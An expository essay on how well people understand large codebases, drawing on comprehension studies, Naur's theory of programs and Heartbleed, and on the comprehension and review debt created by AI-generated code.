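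Those developers were mostly reading changes to systems that they or their colleagues were building. Readers who began with a million unfamiliar lines would also have to learn what the system was for while reading it. A slower pace would help, and even at 100 lines an hour the reading would cost about three million dollars on the same assumptions. Cost can explain why nobody has read a particular system, but people who have read every line may still not understand it. Each of the twenty readers would have read 50,000 lines once, probably missed a good share of the faults in them, and perhaps never learned how her part affects the other nineteen.

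## Does anyone understand the whole of a large codebase?

Suppose each of the twenty readers caught every fault in her own 50,000 lines and could explain what every function there does. They could still miss faults caused by interactions between their parts. If the million lines form 2,000 modules of 500 lines each, there are 2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2 = 1,999,000 pairs of modules. Each reader has 100 modules, which form 4,950 pairs, so the same person has read both modules in 99,000 pairs, or about 5 percent.

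The modules in most of those pairs don't interact. If each module interacts with ten others, only 10,000 pairs matter, or one in 200. A sensible manager would give each reader related modules, so many of the 10,000 pairs would fall within one person's share. But somebody has to know which pairs matter. Spending one minute on each possible pair would take about 33,000 hours, or fifty years at the 660 hours of reading a year assumed earlier. Some faults occur only when three modules interact, and there are about 1.3 billion possible groups of three.

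Software can do part of this work by quickly listing which functions call which others, and that settles many of the pairs. It helps less when two modules interact without calling each other, for example because one writes a file that the other reads the next morning.

### One purpose in several places

A delocalized plan is code that serves a single purpose but is scattered across distant parts of a program. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986), Letovsky and Soloway videotaped six professionals adding a feature to a program that managed names, addresses and phone numbers. The feature was to let a user restore a record deleted earlier in the same session. The program had only about 300 lines in 15 routines (functions), and some participants said its documentation was better than average. Three of the six finished in the 90 minutes allowed.

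The program counted the changes that a user made. It was written in Fortran, an older language, but in Python the important lines would look roughly like this:

```
# in the routine that deletes a record
changes = changes + 1

# in the main routine, at the end of the session
if changes != 0:
    save_database()
```

The program counts changes so that it doesn't save the database when nothing has changed. One participant was writing the restoring routine by copying the deleting routine, which had a line that added one to the count. The documentation told him that the variable held the number of changes made during the session. He said, "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," and copied the line. But restoring a record undoes a change, so he should have subtracted one. With his version, if a user deletes a record and then restores it, the program saves the database even though nothing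 has changed. Letovsky and Soloway think he would have got this right if he had seen the code that checks the count at the end of the session, which was in a routine he wasn't looking at.

Another line set a stored position to zero after a deletion to turn off a shortcut in the search routine. The shortcut reused the previous position when a user asked for the same name twice in a row. The line confused one participant, who followed the variable through the program until he found the reason. A more experienced participant decided at once that zero meant the record no longer existed. That agreed with the documentation but was wrong, and his version of the program sometimes searched the database unnecessarily.

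The program also checked in two places that the database hadn't outgrown its space, once when creating a record and once when reading the saved file. Letovsky and Soloway considered the second check redundant, because the program could never have created a file that was too big. None of the participants noticed this, and even the person who wrote these 300 lines had missed the connection between the two checks. (The second check would be useful if another program could write to the file, but a reader couldn't tell from these lines whether one did.) Letovsky and Soloway argue that programs grow because maintainers assume each line does something essential, so they add code and seldom remove any.

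The study had only six participants, and the researchers picked examples that fitted their explanation instead of counting how often people misread scattered code and grouped code. The mistakes themselves are clear enough, though, and it is easy to see why people made them. Reading the whole program at a careful pace of 200 to 400 lines an hour would have taken 45 to 90 minutes, at least half the time the participants had, while making a plausible guess took a few seconds.

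### Reading as little as possible

*Mental models and software maintenance* (Littman et al., 1987) suggests that such guesses can lead to failed changes. It reports that only the systematic readers, who traced the flow of data first, successfully changed the program, a personnel database. The as-needed readers hadn't learned how its parts affected one another, so they missed interactions between them. It's possible, however, that the better programmers preferred to read systematically.

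Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas made a similar comparison in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, using a library system of 3,600 lines. In a six-hour session, 38 students each made two changes to the system. The researchers counted students as systematic if they spent more than a minute per visit on most of the classes they opened early on. Of the 22 systematic readers, 73 percent got both changes right, compared with 50 percent of the 16 who read code as needed. The two groups took about the same time overall. With groups this small, the gap in success rates could easily be due to chance.

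One of the changes was to remove ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Although an ISBN is a single concept, the code for it was in many places. Twenty-two students left at least one declaration of an ISBN label in place, and 15 removed too much or too little of a test that let people search by title, author or ISBN. The systematic readers didn't read the whole system either; they typically opened fairly few classes and studied those for longer.

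Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, gave each of 12 experienced programmers one change to make to a 636-line text formatter. None of them read the program systematically. On average they looked at less than a third of the code, and nobody looked at much more than half. They never came across the names of about a quarter of its functions. Most did well, but they missed some interactions between distant parts of the code.

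Koenemann and Robertson believe most of these would have become obvious if people had been able to run the program. That's a reasonable defense of as-needed reading, since programmers at work usually can run their code. But the participant who copied the line that adds one could have run his program many times without noticing a problem, because it would still have saved the right data.

Researchers know less about how people read much larger programs. In a 1995 survey of the field, von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment that had used a large program, which they defined as one with more than 40,000 lines. They warned that research on small programs doesn't show how people combine separate pieces of understanding. In their own work with large programs, programmers kept switching between top-down and bottom-up reading.

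Singer and Lethbridge, in *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, followed one engineer for his first two years at a large telecommunications company. They met him every one to six weeks and, at most meetings, asked him to draw a map of the system as he then saw it. When he fixed bugs, he learned only what he needed for the current problem and tended to forget it once he moved on. When he added a new feature, he spent much more time learning how the existing features worked together, using documents and colleagues as well as the code. Singer and Lethbridge conclude that an engineer's goal determines which strategy he uses. They add that trying to understand all the code of a system with millions of lines makes little sense when a change is urgent. Their evidence comes from one person, but it fits the experiments. Even when this engineer wanted a complete picture, he wanted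 an overview of how the features fitted together.

### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that some of what maintainers need to know can't be found in the code or documents. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to fit in something new.

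His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will always want to change a program that is in use, because the world changes and because using the program gives them new ideas.
2. Programmers can usually make a given change in several ways that all produce the right behavior. Some of these fit the program's design, while others are patches that damage it.
3. To find a change that fits, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.
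4. Nobody can reduce this kind of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can give rules for what makes two faces or two tunes alike.
5. So nobody can write the theory down completely. People get it by building the program, or by working closely with others who have it.
6. When the team that has the theory breaks up, the program dies. It may still run and produce useful results, but nobody can change it intelligently.

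Naur supports this with two cases. In one, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and received the full code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documents discussed those facilities at length. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design.

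The other case is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly had problems because they had misunderstood the documentation, and the first group could easily clear these up.

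### Can documents keep a program alive?

The documentation in these cases wasn't enough for two groups of programmers, but better documentation might have been. The person who copied the line about changes needed one more fact, that the program used the count to decide whether to save. Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting each variable's goal as well as what it holds. They believe this would have prevented his mistake, though they hadn't yet tested it.

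Naur could reply that nobody knows in advance which facts to write down. The programmer who agreed the limit with the bank might write a note beside the pause in the shop's payment function, explaining that the bank accepts 200 messages a minute. That helps until the shop opens a second account and somebody needs to know whether the limit applies to each account or to the whole shop. She may be able to answer at once, but she might never have thought to put that in her note.

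The comparison with faces is weaker than Naur's argument needs. People can't give rules for recognising a face, but a stranger can often pick someone out at a station from a photograph. Documents could similarly teach new programmers by describing earlier changes, rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Some readers also object to the idea that a theory belongs to the people who hold it. *Holding A Theory* criticises Naur for encouraging us to imagine programmers alone with theories inseparable from them. This is a fair complaint about some of his wording, but he does say that a team builds the theory and that new members can learn it from old ones.

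Successful takeovers of old code are harder for Naur to explain. Group B's compiler later passed to other programmers in the same organisation, who had no help from group A, and people were still changing it about ten years later. The original structure was still visible by then, but their additions had made it useless. That is evidence for Naur's view that a design decays when people don't understand the reasons for it. But "dead" is a strong word for a program that people can keep changing for years. Lakhotia also managed to modify large programs that other people had written, and 63 percent of the students working on the library system made both changes correctly, though they had never seen the program before.

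Naur allows for some of this. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documents alone, but thinks completely dead programs are probably rare, because new programmers nearly always know something of what the original team knew. He also says a revival is costly at best and may produce a new theory that doesn't quite match the code. This weaker claim is more believable than strict impossibility. New people can understand an old program well enough to change it, but some of their explanations of how it works will be guesses, and there may be nobody left to correct them.

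### Knowledge spread over a team

Most of these studies looked at individuals, and Heinonen and colleagues excluded papers on models shared by groups from their review of research on mental models. But large systems normally belong to teams, whose members don't all need to know the same things. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* that effective teams know who has which knowledge and where it is needed. A developer who doesn't understand the payments module can work without that knowledge as long as she can ask a colleague who has it. Problems start when nobody on the team has it, which is one form of what some authors call comprehension debt or cognitive debt.

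A project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before the project was in serious trouble. A truck factor of one means losing a single person could be enough. One way to estimate it is to use the project's records to find who wrote each file, then count how many of the main authors have to be removed, one by one, before about half the files have no author left.

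This is useful as a warning, but authorship isn't the same as understanding. An author may have forgotten her code, while a colleague who has often reviewed it may know it well. The estimate also doesn't measure whether anyone understands how modules interact. Two people might know the payments module and another two the login module, so the team could lose one from each pair without much harm. But perhaps nobody knows what happens if a customer's login expires halfway through a payment.

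A team's knowledge also shrinks over time. If 15 percent of its members leave each year, fewer than half of the original members remain after five years. Naur says that new members can learn the theory by working with people who have it, much as people learn an instrument by playing it with a teacher's guidance. But he expects some of the theory to change because people differ in background and ability. Those who stay also forget things, as the telecommunications engineer did after fixing a bug, and what they remember can go out of date. Siegmund notes that programs change so much that none of the original code may be left after a few years.

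### Two years of Heartbleed

Everyone may also assume that somebody else has checked a piece of code. The encryption software OpenSSL is open source, so anyone can read its code. In March 2012, its developers released a version with a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with the message's length, and the other sends the same message back.

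OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length of a heartbeat message was correct. An attacker could send a message of one letter, claim that it was about 64,000 letters long, and get back that letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords or secret encryption keys. Researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the fault independently, and it became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. The repair was a small check that makes OpenSSL ignore a heartbeat message if its stated length is greater than the amount of data received.

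The code had been public for about two years by then, and another OpenSSL developer had reviewed it before the release. The check was missing from two similar functions. A programmer who asked where the length came from, and whether she could trust it, could have found the fault by reading a short stretch of code, so Heartbleed isn't an example of a program that was too large to understand. We don't know how many people read either function during those two years, and somebody may have found the fault earlier and kept quiet. The case shows that people can't assume someone has understood a piece of code just because it is public, important and widely used.

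### When nobody needs the whole

Most organisations that used OpenSSL had a sensible reason for not reading it. They used it so that their own programmers wouldn't have to understand the details of encryption. This division of work is an example of information hiding, which the computer scientist David Parnas proposed in the early 1970s. Each module hides a design decision that somebody may want to change, such as how it stores the shop's orders. Other modules use it only through its interface, a description of what it does. Their programmers don't need to know how it stores the orders, or to change their own code if the storage method changes.

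If information hiding works, most people don't need to understand the whole system, and the two million pairs are much less of a problem. Suppose a programmer wants to change a 500-line module that uses ten others, each with a ten-line interface. She has to read 600 lines, whether the system contains a million lines or a hundred million. She can also think of each of the ten modules as one chunk, so what she needs is more likely to fit in working memory.

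Programmers constantly rely on information hiding. The payment function, for example, calls Python's `sorted`, whose code very few of its users have read. Information hiding might also have prevented the mistake in the personnel database. If a single module had managed and saved the records, the line that counts changes would have been close to the test that uses the count, and whoever added the restoring feature would probably have seen both.

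For this to work, an interface has to describe everything that other modules rely on, and the module has to behave as described. Modules also must not affect each other in any other way. Large systems often don't meet these conditions.

Modules can affect each other through shared state, which is data that more than one of them can use or change. The faulty sorting routine rearranges the list it receives. If another module uses the same list to determine which sale came first, its results will now be wrong, even though nobody has changed its code. Heartbleed was a failure of this kind. OpenSSL shared memory with the program that used it, so a missing check in OpenSSL could expose passwords that the rest of the program was handling correctly.

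Timing can also cause errors between modules that work correctly on their own. Suppose a shop has one lamp left, and two customers buy it at the same moment, one on the website and one at the till. The website and till modules both check the stock before either updates it, so both find one lamp, accept the order and set the stock to zero. Each module followed its interface, but the shop has sold the same lamp twice. A reader could study either module closely and still miss the problem, unless she considered what else might be running at the same time.

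People also come to rely on behavior that an interface never promised. The payment function sends payments in order of account number, though this order isn't documented. Suppose somebody writes a program to compare the bank's records with the shop's, and assumes that both are in that order. A programmer who later removes the sorting, because the bank doesn't need it, will break the comparison even though the payment function still behaves as documented. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright of Google. If an interface has enough users, every behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whether or not it is documented.

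Interfaces also leave out most of what Naur meant by a theory. A programmer can learn from them what each module does, but usually not why somebody divided the system that way, which she needs to know when a new demand doesn't fit the existing modules. Group B had a description of the compiler's facilities and still didn't see when to use them.

How much of a system a programmer has to understand depends on what she wants to do with it. If she wants to change how a shop's software stores orders, one module and a few interfaces may be enough. If she wants to guarantee that the software never pays a supplier twice, she has to find every module that can send a payment or retry one after a failure. She also has to be sure she hasn't missed any, which she can't learn from the interfaces of the modules she already knows.

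## What happens to understanding when no person wrote the code?

The obvious way to find every module that can send a payment is to ask the people who wrote the code. Programmers learn a lot about code while writing it, whether or not they mean to. The programmer who wrote the shop's payment function had to choose an order for the payments and learn about the bank's limit before she could think of adding a pause. She probably got some of it wrong at first, but by the time the function worked, she had a mental model of it.

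Suppose she had instead asked a coding agent for a function that pays the suppliers. The agent searches the bank's technical documents, finds the limit of 200 messages a minute and adds the same pause. The five lines are identical to the ones she would have written, and the payments go through. But she hasn't had to learn about the limit. She can still find out by reading the code and asking about the pause, but that is now a separate task, and nothing goes wrong today if she skips it.

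Oertel and colleagues interviewed people who had just written one small piece of code by hand and produced another with a language model. Five said the mistakes they made while programming later helped them find faults, because they knew what could go wrong. Two said they come to understand code mainly by writing and revising it. These are only self-reports, but they fit Naur's argument that programmers get the theory of a program by building it.

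Developers have always used some code that nobody on their team wrote, such as libraries and snippets copied from websites. Tavantzis and colleagues accept this but argue that language models have changed the scale and speed of this practice. Another difference is that a popular library usually has authors who understand it and thousands of other users who may notice its faults, while code that an agent wrote for one shop may have neither.

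### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to work on it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman. The term extends the metaphor of technical debt, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work a team creates for itself later by shipping immature code. A team that accepts code without understanding it saves the time it would have spent working the code out, but has more work to do when it later has to fix or change something.

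The size of the debt depends on what people still have to do with the code. A script that someone runs once and deletes leaves no debt, however little they understood of it, but the same script may leave a large one if it becomes part of a company's payroll system.

Many authors use the term "cognitive debt", but they disagree about whether it applies to a person or a team. Oertel and colleagues define it for one person and one task. Margaret-Anne Storey, whose writing made the term popular, uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding. Tavantzis and colleagues adopt a definition that covers both.

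A team can be in good shape even if most of its members don't understand much of its code, as long as they can ask somebody who does. When people write code by hand, there is nearly always such a person at the start, because the writer had to work the code out. With generated code, there may be nobody to ask from the first day. A truck factor calculated from the project's records may not show this, since the records can list whoever submitted the code as its author.

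Tavantzis and colleagues explain that Storey also separates cognitive debt from technical debt, which is in the code, and intent debt, which is the loss of any record of goals and reasons. The payment function could have all three. It has some technical debt if the 0.3 is buried in a loop, where a programmer might not find it when the bank changes its limit. It has cognitive debt if nobody on the team knows about the limit, and intent debt if nobody wrote it down. Moving the number to a settings file would fix only the technical debt.

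Most of what practitioners say about this debt comes from blog posts and company articles. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 such sources, and many of the writers said the debt builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. One claimed that a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The review can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding" and so mostly found people who thought there was a problem.

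Some developers knowingly take on the debt. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies. Several said they had accepted code they knew they didn't understand, because it worked and they had deadlines. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", one said, adding that he had no choice but to keep going.

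Students can struggle to understand generated code within weeks of adding it to a project. Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students, who worked in teams on a phone app for eight weeks and could use any AI tool. Some pasted in generated code at one stage of the project and couldn't follow it when they had to change it at a later stage. Others used the tools to explain code, and one rewrote each generated piece until he understood it before adding it to the project. Ahmad points out that students often turn to a language model because they lack the knowledge needed to check its answers. His evidence is what students chose to write about themselves, though, and nobody tested their understanding.

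### Planted faults in written and generated code

Oertel and colleagues did test this in an experiment. Each of the 35 participants got three small Java tasks, such as turning percentages into grades. They read each task's description before learning whether they would write the code themselves, produce it with a language model in a chat window, or skip the task. Their solutions had to pass tests. The participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to memorise anything.

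The researchers then planted small faults in each person's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the task she had skipped, and asked her to find them without any other tools. Everyone worked under every condition (a crossover design), so the researchers could compare each person's performance across conditions. They varied which task went with which condition, and the order.

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
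|---|---|---|---|
| Faults planted per person | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Correct lines wrongly marked as faults | 3 | 4 | 17 |

In a model that allows for differences between people and between tasks, participants needed about twice as long per fault in unseen code as in code they had generated. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the participants learned something from writing prompts, testing the results and getting them corrected.

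The difference between self-written and generated code is smaller and less certain. People found 124 of 140 faults in their own code and 112 of 140 in generated code, a difference of about one fault for every three people. They also took about 22 percent less time per fault in their own code, though plausible values range from 1 to 38 percent.

Some of this advantage came from remembering the text. Participants said they recognised 59.3 percent of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original line, compared with 34.3 percent in generated code. Applied to the totals, these averages suggest that they recognised about 74 faults from memory in their own code and 38 in generated code. They found about 76 percent of the roughly 66 remaining faults in their own code and 72 percent of the roughly 102 in generated code. Participants therefore did only slightly better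 on their own code when the faults recognised from memory are excluded. This is a rough calculation, and those faults may also have been easier to find.

Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. They reply that recall and comprehension both help people work on code, and that people who rated their understanding higher also found faults faster, by about 20 percent for each step on a five-point scale. That's reasonable, but people searched for the faults in the same session they produced the code, and they would probably forget exact lines early. The experiment didn't test how the self-written and generated code would compare a year later.

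The participants also saved a lot of time, averaging 14 and a half minutes with the language model and almost 25 minutes without it. In exchange, they spent an extra half a minute searching and were slightly more likely to miss a fault. If those were the only drawbacks, most people would gladly accept them.

There are several reasons to expect a different balance in real work:

- Each task needed only one method, so nobody had to understand how distant parts of a large system affect each other.
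- The participants used a chat window. An agent would have left them with less to do, and so probably with less to learn.
- The language model was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, which ran on the researchers' own equipment with its reasoning mode turned off. When they tried it on the grading task, it failed on the first attempt ten times out of ten. Its users may have learned more from correcting it than they would from a model that got things right.

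Oertel and colleagues mention another possibility, that a better model would write code closer to what people expect and so easier to understand.

The unequal number of faults is a smaller concern. The researchers put five in the unseen code so that people couldn't guess how many were left. Readers should find a fault sooner when there are more of them, so the difference probably made unseen code look slightly better on time per fault.

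How people used the model also seems to have mattered. Those whose final code contained more of the model's lines, and those who copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find faults. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and weaker programmers may have relied on the model more. The result does fit the interviews, in which ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one summed up his method as "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking when people used the model, even though they had more time for it.

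Participants had only a partial sense of the difference between self-written and generated code. Before they knew what the study was about, 18 of the 33 whose ratings the researchers kept rated their understanding of both pieces of code equally. Twelve rated their own code higher, and three rated the generated code higher. When asked afterwards about programming in general, everyone agreed that they understand generated code less well than their own.

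### Other experiments on generated code

Oertel and colleagues summarise four other experiments, which gave mixed results. In two, people understood less when a machine did more of the work. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the assistant write the code. Balepur and colleagues compared 54 students who built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

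The other two studies found no such loss overall. In the Copilot experiment by Qiao and colleagues, described earlier, the 15 participants understood the codebase no better with the assistant, but this isn't evidence that they understood less. Those who frequently checked the assistant's work tended to understand more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between 21 people working with and without AI. However, a group in that study that let the AI direct the work did well only while they had its help, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

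These null results are weak evidence against the other results, because an experiment with 15 or 21 people could miss even a fairly large difference. The experiments also tested different things. A quiz about a library measures what someone has learned for future use, while a question about their own website measures what they know about a particular piece of code, and the same person could do badly on one and well on the other.

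The comparison between agents and chatbots may be the most relevant to large synthesized systems. Both groups used AI, so their scores presumably differed because of how much each tool left for people to do. A chatbot user has to copy the code into the right file and check whether it works, which gives her some reason to look at it, whereas an agent can do both steps for her. These results lead us to expect that people would know less about code from agents than Oertel and colleagues found they knew about code from a chat window, although no single experiment has compared all these conditions.

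### Reviewing more changes

A reviewer can build some of the understanding that the person who generated the code missed by asking about anything odd in the pull request. But this takes time, and if a team produces many more changes, its reviewers have less time for each.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each merged per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

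The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human-written review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

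The percentages hide how many more changes went in without human review. We can apply them to every 100 pull requests at the start and the 310 that replaced them (roughly, since the periods may not match exactly):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| A human-written review comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

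Reviewers hadn't become lazy, since as a group they commented on more pull requests than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. But nine times as many pull requests were now merged without any human review.

Review comments don't reliably show whether a reviewer understood a change. She may approve it without comment because she read every line and had no objections, or comment on it without understanding it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, people left about 9 percent more comments on the AI-authored ones and took about 20 percent longer to finish reviewing them. Reviewers may have found these harder to follow, or the changes the company labeled as AI-authored may have been more complicated.

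The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it could miss many defects. It also doesn't show whether anyone understands the code, because a team can leave a working function in place for years without anyone knowing how it works, and may be particularly reluctant to remove one that nobody can explain.

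Public projects appear to get even less human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61 percent of the pull requests and only reviews by AI agents for another 23 percent. People had visibly taken part in reviewing the other 16 percent.

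These figures don't show that nobody looked at the rest. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer might have read it closely and approved it without commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment.

Differences between projects also explain much of the 61 percent. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the data, reviewers didn't neglect a change because an agent had written it. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 29 percent of the agents' pull requests in these projects and 35 percent of the people's. The share in which people had visibly taken part was almost the same, at 30 and 31 percent.

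Even if people review agents' and programmers' changes at the same rate, they may understand the agents' changes less well. A programmer who writes a change by hand at least understands it at the time, even if nobody reviews it, but perhaps no one has ever understood an agent's unreviewed change. A comment on a pull request also doesn't always show that someone read the code. In these projects, about 26 percent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2 percent on human-written ones. Someone can give such an instruction after reading only an error message. Some of the remaining comments only said the change looked good.

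Reviewers seem to know they can no longer assume an author understands her code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that they mostly didn't reject AI-written changes on principle. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether it had a clear purpose and a limited scope, and whether a person had checked it, would answer questions and would take responsibility for it afterwards. These are self-reports, and reviewers may be less strict when they have many pull requests waiting. But the answers suggest reviewers want somebody to have understood a change before they try to understand it themselves.

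### A million lines that nobody typed

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is an insider's account of how a team at OpenAI built a product in which people wrote none of the code. The team started with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the codebase had about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers had done most of this work, and the team had since grown to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and a few outside were testing it.

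Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so an engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day to cover everything she submitted. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, that takes six to twelve hours. This estimate is rough because the million lines include documentation, which people can read faster, but leave out lines that Codex later deleted. Even so, these engineers could hardly have read everything carefully and still done their other work.

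They didn't try to. People could review a pull request but didn't have to, and the team passed almost all reviewing to other agents. Lopopolo says the engineers spent their time on other things:

- They decided what to build next and turned users' feedback into requirements that a change had to meet.
- They checked results. As the agents produced more code, people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex the means to run the program and record videos of a fault before and after a repair.
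- They set rules for the structure of the code, such as which layers could depend on which, and had software enforce them.
- When Codex got stuck, they worked out which tool or document it lacked and had it add the missing piece.

The engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until there was too much of it. They then wrote down their principles and had agents look for violations. Lopopolo says people could review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute.

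Some of these activities produce understanding. An engineer who decides how the layers of a system depend on each other knows something important about it, and someone who tests a feature every day knows a lot about what it does. That may be enough for many purposes, but it wouldn't help much in explaining why a particular function waits 0.3 seconds. The team's standard for readable code had also changed. Lopopolo says the code doesn't always suit human tastes, and that this is fine if the code is correct, maintainable and legible to future runs of the agent.

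The team may have written down more of its reasons than most teams do. Codex couldn't use anything that existed only in a chat or in somebody's head, so the engineers kept moving that knowledge into the codebase, along with plans and records of decisions. That should reduce intent debt, and new engineers could read the same documents. Naur would doubt that documents can record everything. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed had the same doubt about agents, because people share some reasons only by word of mouth and a model "has no way to ask".

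Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, noted in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that the measures in Lopopolo's article aimed to keep the code maintainable, and that she found no verification of what the product does. She also pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo does mention checks on behavior, such as the videos, but gives no results from them. He also reports no test of what the engineers understood, so we can't tell whether they could explain the system without asking Codex. He says the team doesn't yet know how well such a codebase will remain coherent over several years.

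### Hours of reading a month

After a financial services company began using Cursor, a tool that writes code, its output rose from 25,000 lines a month to 250,000, and it soon had a backlog of a million lines waiting for review. These figures come from Joni Klippert, the chief executive of StackHawk, a security company that was working with the firm. The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026) and DT Next's *The big bang* both carried her account, from a *New York Times* story that didn't name the firm. StackHawk benefits if people worry about unreviewed code, and we don't know how the financial company counted its lines, so the figures are only a rough example.

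We can work out how much reading they would mean at the usual 200 to 400 lines an hour. Assume, as before, that one person can do 660 hours of careful reading a year, or 55 a month:

| | Lines | Hours of reading | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month before | 25,000 | 63 to 125 | 1 to 2 |
| Each month after | 250,000 | 625 to 1,250 | 11 to 23 |
| Backlog | 1,000,000 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 45 to 91 for one month |

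The amount of new code each month matters more than the backlog. A firm could pay once for the four to eight person-years needed to read a million lines, but here another million would arrive every four months. Just keeping up would take 11 to 23 people reading full time.

Larger organisations can have far more code to read. One interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues said that AI-generated code at his organisation had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. Reading that would take between 37,500 and 75,000 hours a month, or roughly 700 to 1,400 full-time readers. Another interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them.

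Some of the people who gave up found ways to carry on without understanding the code. One described handing a bug to an agent, having it find and repair the cause, then running the tests. Lyu and colleagues say that this bypasses comprehension debt without reducing it, and only 54 percent of the practitioners they surveyed rated the approach effective. Another interviewee proposed keeping the specification and the tests, and regenerating the code whenever it needed to change. Nobody would have to understand any particular version of the code, but someone would still have to understand the specification well enough to notice if it left out the bank's limit.

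## Can synthesized programs be kept within what people can understand?

A team that regenerates its code whenever it needs a change gives up on understanding any particular version. The opposite approach is to have the machine search for programs that people can understand and discard the rest, which requires a way to test whether people can understand a given program.

One possible test of whether people can understand a synthesized program comes from machine learning, where a model is a formula or set of rules that a computer has derived from data. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. In the strictest sense, the person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once.

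Plain rules can fail this test if there are enough of them. Suppose a program is a list of 10,000 rules and returns the answer from the first one that applies. To be sure that rule 9,000 settles a case, a reader has to check that none of the 8,999 rules before it applies. Each check may be easy, but few people would finish them all without a mistake.

A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, can pass one version of the test and fail another. A tree that takes 20 questions to reach each answer can contain more than a million questions in total. At ten seconds a question, a person could follow one case in 200 seconds but would need about 2,900 hours to read the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed to produce a single output. He concludes that rule lists and decision trees aren't inherently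 interpretable, and that a huge one may be less transparent than a small neural network, which is a model made of numerical weights.

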